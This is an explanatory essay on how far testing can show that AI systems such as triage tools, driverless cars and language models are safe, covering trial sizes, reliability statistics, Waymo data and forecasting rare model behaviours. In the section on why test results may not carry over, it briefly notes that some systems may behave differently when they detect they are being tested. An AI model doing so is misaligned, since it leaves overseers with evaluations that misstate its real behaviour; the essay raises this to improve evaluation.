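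Trials are also too small to find rare harms. Nobody attributed a serious adverse event to the tool in the Kenyan trial. But if the tool seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, there would still be about a 63% chance that it harmed none of the 4,693 patients in its group. At that rate, a health service that used the tool for a million visits a year could expect about 100 such cases, so someone has to keep looking for them after the trial ends.

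### Should AI have to beat people or a stricter standard?

MASAI and the Kenyan trial both compared AI with current practice. The argument for this standard is that patients will get current practice if the AI is rejected. At the invented hospital, the tool misses 10 of 200 urgent scans and the doctors miss 16. If that difference is real and the extra false alarms are tolerable, a rule allowing at most 2 misses would exclude the tool, and six more patients a year would have an urgent scan overlooked than with the tool, until someone built a better one.

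One good reason to hold an AI tool that will be used nationally to a stricter standard than one doctor is that its mistakes can spread further. If 50 hospitals buy the same tool, they share its errors, and a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same wrong answer. Average accuracy at one hospital doesn't measure this risk.

Current practice can also be a very low standard. If judges needlessly jail large numbers of low-risk people, an algorithm that jails slightly fewer of them is better than the judges but still jails many people needlessly. That is a reason to demand better decisions from the courts, but not to keep the judges' worse ones in the meantime. The case for waiting is much stronger when a better alternative is close, or when adopting the algorithm would make later improvements harder.

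Judging a system against human performance also requires choosing which humans to compare it with. In the British study, Google's system caught 54.1% of cancers and the first radiologist to read each mammogram caught 43.7%. But a second radiologist normally reads it too, so doing better than the first reader doesn't show that the system could replace both. MASAI's comparison with double reading was closer to what patients receive. The British percentages can't be compared with MASAI's 73.8%, partly because the British researchers followed women for 39 months and so had longer to discover cancers that screening had missed.

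Evaluators must also decide how much worse than people an AI may be. MASAI's margin would have allowed up to 20% more interval cancers, or about 19 cases beyond the 93 in the standard group. That may be a reasonable trade for nearly halving the number of readings in a country short of radiologists, but it is a value judgment, and describing the AI as "as good as doctors" hides it. The British study set its margin at 5%. Patients could reasonably ask who chose these margins and what benefit patients were meant to get in return.

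The human performance that AI is judged against may fall once people start using AI. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain the drop. But if doctors lose skill, a tool that never improves will look better by comparison each year. A hospital can guard against this by measuring its doctors' performance before it installs the tool and using that result as the baseline.

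## How much can testing prove before a system is used?

The Kenyan trial was too small to reliably reveal a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of including at least one affected patient, it would have needed about 30,000 patients in the group whose clinicians had the tool. The same arithmetic applies to testing any system before use. A few hundred cases are enough to measure common errors, but ruling out rare ones can take more cases than anyone could collect.

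### From test cases to future cases

The invented hospital's tool missed 10 of last year's 200 urgent scans. The hospital can use this result to predict how often the tool will miss urgent scans in future only if the 200 scans are like a random sample from the tool's operational profile. A system's operational profile is the mix of cases it meets in real use and how often each kind occurs. The hospital also has to set its scoring rule before the test. If staff can decide afterwards that a difficult scan wasn't urgent, the number of misses will shrink.

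The hospital then has to allow for chance. For 10 misses in 200, Clopper-Pearson, a standard exact method, gives a 95% interval from 2.4% to 9.0%. If the true miss rate were 2.4%, the tool would have only a 2.5% chance of missing 10 or more, and if it were 9.0%, the same chance of missing 10 or fewer. The tool just met the hospital's 5% limit last year, but its long-run miss rate could easily be 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, it would have had to miss 4 or fewer of the 200.

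### The rule of three

The best result a test can give is no failures at all, and even that supports only a limited claim. Suppose the supplier promises that a new version of the invented tool misses fewer than 1 urgent scan in 10,000. If the tool misses each urgent scan with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting through n scans without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital can rule out a miss rate of p or higher, with 95% confidence, if a perfect run would then happen at most 5% of the time. It therefore needs the n at which:

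(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n cases without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Promised miss rate | Urgent scans without a miss | Time at 200 urgent scans a year |
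|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 years |

Even a tool that was better than promised would probably fail the last of these tests. If the new version missed 1 urgent scan in 20,000, half the rate the supplier promised, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 scans without a miss. One miss wouldn't prove the promise false, but the hospital would then need about 47,000 scans in all, which would take 237 years.

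A group of 150 similar hospitals could collect 30,000 urgent scans in a year. But they would have to assume that the tool works equally well on all their scanners and patients, and someone would have to establish the right answer for every urgent scan, including those the tool marked as routine. The supplier would also have to leave the tool unchanged for the year.

### Failure rates that nobody has time to test

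Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before anyone tried to certify a neural network. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that the requirement is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

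Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and they would need several failures for a good estimate. Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than 10 copies.

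Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't solve the problem either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's chance of failing on any one input fell from 98% with one bug removed to less than 0.1% with six removed. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later one takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

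They also calculated what someone who knows nothing else about a program should conclude from a run without failures. If it has run for t₀ hours, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. To have a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, someone would first have to observe the program running for a billion hours without one.

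In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reported that requirements had become stricter without matching progress in testing. The protection system of a nuclear reactor then proposed for Britain was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier. How low a failure rate can be shown depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it. They also rejected a common reading of their work, that no software can ever be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. People can make a much stronger claim about a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system than about the sprawling software used in air traffic control.

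These limits make little difference to a claim that a triage tool misses about 5% of urgent scans, but they matter much more when a system makes thousands of unchecked decisions an hour and a single failure can kill someone.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives Kalra and Paddock's answer as 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three applied to the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer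 than people, in a test that allowed for deaths, would take about 5 billion miles, or more than 220 years for the same fleet.

This calculation leaves out everything engineers know about the car before it reaches the road. Zhao and colleagues try to include that knowledge with conservative Bayesian inference. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. If the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone could defend a probability for every failure rate. The conservative method requires only a few statements that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its design goal". It then reports the least favourable conclusion from all the priors that fit these statements.

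Write ε for the death rate that the designers aim for, θ for the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car achieves it, and p for the death rate that she wants to rule out. If the car drives n miles without a death, the least favourable prior puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. The odds that the car's death rate is below p are then approximately:

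odds = θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1. An assessor who is already 90% confident starts at 9 to 1, so the road test only has to double the odds or slightly more. One who is 10% confident starts at 1 to 9, and the test has to multiply the odds by 171. Zhao and colleagues use a design goal 100 times safer than human drivers, with these results:

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as people |
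|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The first and last rows are their figures. The middle one follows from the formula and is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Earlier evidence can reduce the driving needed by about three-quarters, but only for someone already 90% sure that the car is far safer than it needs to be.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that that much confidence could come from a separate safety system, one that only has to bring the car to a safe stop and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. It could also come from the developers' record. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, someone with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. But each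 of the eight would have to be a similar car that had turned out to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and no company could know that without billions of miles of driving, so the separate safety system seems the better basis for now.

The method keeps an assessor from claiming more than her starting assumptions allow. If the design goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, no number of death-free miles can support a claim that it is 200 times safer. A death also sharply increases the distance required. To rule out a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor who began with 90% confidence would need 3.88 billion miles. A more common Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all death rates as equally likely, requires 1.15 billion.

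Good statistics can't make up for poor records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to let a driverless car carry out its next move or to step in. It can fail by stepping in unnecessarily or by not stepping in when it should. Some logs record that a failure happened but not which kind. They show that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Even with better logs, a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't prove that it had to brake. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't, much as the bail researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

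Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for cases where nobody can collect enough evidence in advance. A company would start with a small fleet of cars and predict safe operation only for a limited period. If the cars had no failures in that period, the evidence would support a longer prediction and a larger fleet. This limits the initial risk but does not remove it, since the first passengers and the people around them are exposed to it while the company collects evidence.

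### What Waymo's mileage shows about deaths

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety page. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

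The latest peer-reviewed study that Waymo lists covers much less driving, 56.7 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues divided the crashes into eleven types. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to a summary of earlier work in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo uses the same methods for its newer figures and publishes the data behind them, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

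The comparison has to be adjusted because companies must report even a slight scrape by a driverless car, while people don't report many of their crashes to the police. Waymo assumes 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. This correction can't explain the result, because without it Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

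There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. If we treat the human figure as exact, 3 crashes are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. That is strong evidence about the combined category, but it doesn't show how many of the 3 crashes were fatal. At the national rate for 2013, there would have been about 3 deaths over the same distance with human drivers. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes motorways and country roads, but it shows how few deaths there would be to count.

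There is good reason to expect fewer deaths as well, because Waymo's cars eliminate drunk driving, speeding and phone use by the driver, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. But a fall in serious injuries doesn't guarantee a similar fall in deaths. Reductions differ by type of crash. On Waymo's figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%. If driverless cars have a rare fault that human drivers don't, such as failing to recognise an unusual obstacle at speed, it could cause deaths without adding much to the number of injuries.

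The figures also cover only certain kinds of driving. Waymo leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little, and the cities where it operates get hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have noted that the cars use urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Within these limits, the evidence is about as good as this kind gets. But Waymo could not have collected it before putting the cars into service, because most of the miles came from giving people rides.

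### Why a good test result may not carry over

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble future cases and that the system stays the same. If either assumption is wrong, the 95% confidence level no longer applies to future cases, and a larger test makes the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

Test data often contains the wrong mix of cases. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of brain scans for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. People seldom have a scan without a reason, so a collection of scans may contain far more patients with the disease than healthy people. Developers may also balance their data deliberately to give a model enough of the rarer cases.

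A balanced test set can greatly overstate how often an urgent label is right. Suppose the supplier of the invented tool tested it on 1,000 urgent scans and 1,000 others. The tool caught 950 of the urgent scans and wrongly marked 50 of the others as urgent, so 95% of its urgent labels were right. At the hospital, only 1% of scans are urgent. With the same error rates, in 20,000 hospital scans the tool correctly marks 190 as urgent and wrongly marks 990, so only 16% of its urgent labels are right. The supplier's figure was accurate for its own test, but a radiologist who relied on it would expect nearly every urgent label to be right.

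A mix of test inputs that is correct for one site may be wrong for another. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system's reliability differed greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another.

A system can also do well on a test because the test cases were in its training data. Adel and colleagues describe overfitting, in which a model learns its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Suppose the invented tool misses 8% of urgent scans that are new to it. The hospital tests it on 200 urgent scans, but half of them were in its training data, and it gets all of those right. It will miss about 8 of the 200, or 4%. The specification allows 5%, so a tool that should fail would pass. If a language model was trained on much of the web, its training data may include public tests and their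 answers, and people outside the company usually can't check.

Updates cause a different problem, because all the evidence is about the old version. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death. For an assessor who began with 90% confidence, that is just enough to show that the car is as safe as human drivers. The company then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it has to drive another 19 million miles without a death. If she is 80% sure, it has to drive about 170 million, more than the old version did.

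That last figure reflects the weaker evidence for the new version, despite the assessor's 80% confidence in an improvement. She had strong reasons to think that the old version was 100 times safer than people, but she has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases, which Waymo defends as normal in vehicle safety research and necessary to have enough data. The total is good evidence about the service as a whole, but it can't establish that the latest release is as safe as earlier ones.

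Some systems may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, in which case the results don't show how they behave in use. Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't help, because the systems can detect those too.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Three kinds of test can find in a day a failure that would take years to appear in ordinary use. In a stress test, testers give the system unusually difficult inputs, such as scans blurred by a patient's movement. In a simulation, they create situations that would be too dangerous or too rare to wait for. In red-teaming, they try to make the system fail in the ways an attacker or a careless user might.

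Testers can't tell from the failures they find this way how often the system will fail in use. Suppose the invented tool misses 60 of 400 blurred urgent scans, or 15%. If only 2% of the hospital's urgent scans are blurred and the tool misses 4.8% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 4.8%, or about 5%. The hospital can calculate this because it knows how common blurred scans are. When a red team finds a strange combination of features that makes the tool fail, usually nobody knows how often that combination occurs. The number of failures found also depends on how long and how skilfully people looked, so a tool with 12 known failures may be safer than one with 3.

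Passing a stress test means less for software than for a bridge. A bridge that holds 60 tonnes will hold 40, so engineers can test it with a heavier load than it will carry in use. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of any one stress. The invented tool could read a blurred scan correctly and still fail on a sharp one. Littlewood and Strigini therefore consider stress testing much more useful for finding bugs than for measuring reliability.

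Testers can estimate a failure rate from simulation if they know how much more often dangerous situations occur in their tests than on real roads, because they can then give each failure less weight to compensate. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods generally depend on detailed data or a validated simulator. They also cite *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which argues that tests built from traffic scenarios need firmer rules for when to stop, how to estimate the remaining risk and how far to trust the simulator. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini welcomed the very long simulated tests that cheap computing had made possible, but warned that the main doubt then becomes whether the test software works properly and judges the results correctly. A million simulated miles prove little if the simulator never includes a child running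 into the road or doesn't count hitting one as a crash.

Such tests are much better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system demonstrated 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers also found dangerous situations that were not previously known to make it fail. Even if the simulator were wrong by a factor of ten, the system would still be far too dangerous to release, but an error that large could overturn a finding that a car was slightly safer than human drivers.

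Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. But human drivers had caused every crash in the study, so the results can't show whether the software would cause fatal crashes of its own.

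## Can the consequences of using the system be foreseen?

Tests cover only selected cases, so anyone who relies on an AI system also has to predict what it will output in other cases and what will happen when people act on its outputs. The two predictions need different evidence. The invented hospital might know almost exactly how many urgent scans its tool will miss but fail to foresee that radiologists will start leaving the routine pile until the next morning.

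### Can people tell where a model will fail?

People usually judge ability by extrapolation, assuming for example that someone who can solve a differential equation can add up a bill. This often fails with language models, whose abilities researchers call "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence and areas of high error, which users can't locate at first. A model may answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same.

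In a field experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues first released in 2023, AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks. But on a complex managerial task beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it, as Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Open-Box Fallacy*. In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and newer models still made errors on questions that people considered easy. Users therefore had no level of difficulty below which they could safely stop checking.

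Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people judge where else a model will succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' performance did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the cases that people chose to give them. Suppose a user gives a weak model 100 easy cases and it gets 98 right. A stronger model impresses her, so she gives it the same 100 cases and 200 harder ones. It gets 98 of the easy cases and 150 of the harder ones right. Her error rate rises from 2% to 17% because she trusted the stronger model with harder cases.

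*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites a safety report's finding that leading systems excel in difficult fields but still sometimes fail at counting, spatial reasoning and recovering from errors in longer tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people misjudge AI because they expect it to have abilities that support human performance, such as monitoring one's own work. A model may continue a calculation after making a mistake that a person would often notice within a few steps.

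Researchers can sometimes find out why a small system performs unevenly. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a network trained on an artificial task in which the right prediction depended on an intermediate sum. The network learned to compute that sum better for some inputs than for others, which partly explained its uneven performance. With large models, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires, so they usually can't trace errors this way.

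Teaching people about a model's weak spots helps a little. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for types of question on which a model failed often enough to justify a warning. For each type, they measured coverage, which is its share of all the model's errors, and the error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. If a model makes 100 errors in total, and 20 of them are among 50 questions about converting units, that type has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 20/30, or 0.67.

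The researchers looked for patterns with an error ratio above 0.5. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so a user who learned it would have had no warning of the other 88.8%. People who learned patterns like these became better at anticipating errors, but their accuracy when working with the AI did not improve. This may be because someone can correctly decide not to use the AI and still be unable to solve the problem alone. In a hospital, a doctor could refer the case to a specialist, so the warning might be more useful there than in the experiment.

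### Predicting success from what a task demands

Since intuition is unreliable, some researchers have tried to predict errors statistically. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compares what a question demands with what a model can do. Its 18 rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and areas of knowledge such as natural science. Each rubric rates a question from 0, meaning the question doesn't require that ability or knowledge, to 5 or more.

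GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. The researchers then had 15 language models answer the questions and plotted how each model's success fell as the demands rose. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For each model, they also trained a small program to estimate from a question's ratings how likely the model was to answer it correctly.

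One of the models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, so the model should do well, and it got 90.5% right. Typical questions from OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, require levels of about 4 and sometimes 5, and the model got 13.3% right. Both benchmarks are meant to measure mathematical reasoning, so a buyer who had seen only the higher score might have greatly overestimated how well the model would do on harder problems.

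The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the method separates successes from failures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
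| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

These results make the method better at predicting how many of 1,000 new cases will go wrong than which ones. Given one case the model got right and one it got wrong on new benchmarks, the method rates the one it got wrong as safer about a quarter of the time. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88% for predictions on new tasks. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which comes from familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions.

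Predictions deteriorated most for models that reason at length before answering. In Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint, AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because they had too few questions hard enough for the best models to get wrong. Today's models are stronger than o1, so the method needs harder questions to remain useful. The published version covers only language models, so a hospital would need new scales for systems that read scans.

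*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes matching cognitive capability profiles to jobs, weighting each ability by its importance to the task. It argues that predictability should matter more than reliability. This is persuasive when someone else can take over the difficult cases. A tool that fails on 10% of cases, all of them scans of children, is easier to use safely than one that fails on an unknown 5%. But if nobody else can read the children's scans, knowing about the failures in advance does not help those patients.

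### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer may also want to know whether a model will ever do something it has not done in testing. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that behaviour too rare to appear in testing can occur often enough to matter after release, because so many people use these models.

The rule of three uses only the number of failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also uses how close each query came to causing one. The paper estimates a query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A query that looks harmless after one answer might still produce the behaviour once in 1,000 answers.

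The researchers convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the sample and fit a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, and a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed, even from a sample of only 1,000. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

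Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of causing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The value of −ln p has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. If the line holds, it will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

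Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A forecast of 1% could thus mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. That may be precise enough to decide whether a problem needs urgent work, but not to certify that a model is safe. Across all sample sizes for this task, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores underestimated the true value 72% of the time.

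Underestimating the probability of a rare event is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it gives developers false confidence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring estimates that lets evaluators penalise underestimates more heavily.

The method assumes that future queries will resemble the sample. This may not stay true, because attackers adapt when an attempt fails and users find new purposes for a model. With only ten scores, a couple of unusual queries can also tilt the line. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 30% of a collection of harmful requests could be used to reliably forecast worst-case risk for the other 70%. But the collection contained 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, and the researchers split it at random, so versions of the same request probably fell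 on both sides, which makes the test easier than predicting the effect of new requests.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to AI agents and trains them so that a small sample gives a better forecast of their worst failures. It also warns that some alternative methods deliberately provoke many failures during testing, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe.

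### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Even a perfect forecast of a system's outputs does not cover how people will act on them. Suppose radiologists at the invented hospital used to read scans in the order they arrived, and each scan waited four hours on average. The tool now marks 1,180 scans a year as urgent, including 990 false alarms, and the radiologists read these within half an hour. If they otherwise work as before, the average wait for all scans stays at four hours, and routine scans, including those of the 10 patients whose urgent scans the tool misses, wait about 13 minutes longer on average. But if radiologists take "routine" to mean that a scan can wait until morning, those 10 patients could wait most of a day longer, even though the tool's outputs and accuracy are the same.

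Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. Machine learning normally assumes that a model's predictions have no effect on the data, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the idea. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, an American property website whose estimates of house prices affect what buyers pay. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a loop in which developers fit a model to data, the model's use changes the data, and they fit the model again.

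In lending, the loop can make a mistake permanent. Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 similar people, of whom 10% would default at a low interest rate and 20% at a high rate, because the payments are larger. The bank charges the high rate to anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%.

| Model's first prediction | Rate the bank charges | Borrowers who default | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
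| 14% | Low | 100 | 10% |
| 16% | High | 200 | 20% |

Both retrained models are now perfectly accurate and will stay that way, but an initial difference of two percentage points has caused 100 more people to default. The bank can't discover this by checking its predictions against its records, because the two match. It would have to offer the low rate to some of the borrowers the model labels risky and see whether they default.

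Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions affect the data, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable. This answers the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any influential forecast would make itself wrong. Traffic forecasts, for example, can change traffic, because drivers avoid a road when they expect a jam. Suppose the chance of a jam is 90% minus 0.8 times the forecast. A forecast of 90% would be far too high, because the chance of a jam would fall to 18%, but a forecast of 50% would be exactly right. A city would probably prefer a less accurate forecast that kept the road clear.

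People also change their behaviour to get a better prediction. If a lender's model favours applicants with a high bank balance, some will borrow from relatives for a month before they apply. The balance then becomes a worse guide to who will repay than it was in the lender's test data.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that medical predictions are often made so that doctors can prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a tool warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and without treatment 60 of them would. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 45 of those cases, so only 15 patients deteriorate. In the hospital's records, 85 of the 100 warnings now look like false alarms. If developers retrain the tool on these records, it may rate such patients as low-risk and stop warning about them.

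### Hazard analysis and impact assessment

Organisations can look for such effects before they start using a system. In a hazard analysis, the people who know the work take a description of each step, including what staff do with the output, and ask how it could fail, who would be harmed and what would prevent or reveal the failure. They produce a list of hazards, with a planned response to each and someone responsible for it. The invented hospital's list might include these:

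| What could go wrong | Change before launch | What to watch in use |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists leave routine scans until the next day | Set a maximum wait for every scan | Longest wait in the routine pile |
| False alarms delay urgent patients | Raise the threshold for an urgent label | Number of scans marked urgent each month |
| A fault makes the tool mark everything routine | Prepare to return to reading in order of arrival | Whether a known urgent scan, sent through each morning, comes back urgent |

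An impact assessment covers more than failures, because a system that works as intended can still harm people. It starts with the system's purpose, the people it will affect, the data it uses and the alternatives, and should end with a decision to proceed, change the plan or stop. The US memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before they use high-impact AI. They must state the expected benefit, assess the quality of the data and the possible effects on the public, and have an official accept the remaining risk. If the bank had examined how interest rates affect defaults as part of an assessment, it could have found the loop that its accuracy checks did not detect.

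There is little evidence on how often assessments change what organisations do. Readers of a published assessment usually can't tell whether it changed anything, because they can't see what the organisation had planned before the assessment. If agencies recorded their plans at the start, researchers could count how many systems they later dropped, restricted or redesigned. Without such a record, an assessment that improved a project can look the same as one that officials wrote to justify a decision they had already made.

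An assessment is also less likely to matter if no result would stop the project. Konrad and colleagues make a similar criticism of a New York City law that requires employers to have hiring tools audited for bias. The law sets no level of disparity at which an employer must stop using the tool. A hospital could avoid this weakness by deciding before the assessment which findings would rule the tool out.

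### Silent running and staged release

Some mistakes in these forecasts only become visible when the system runs on real cases. In silent running, also called shadow mode, the system processes real cases alongside existing practice, but nobody sees its outputs at the time. Staff later compare the outputs with their own decisions and with what happened to the patients. Because the outputs were hidden, they can't have changed what happened.

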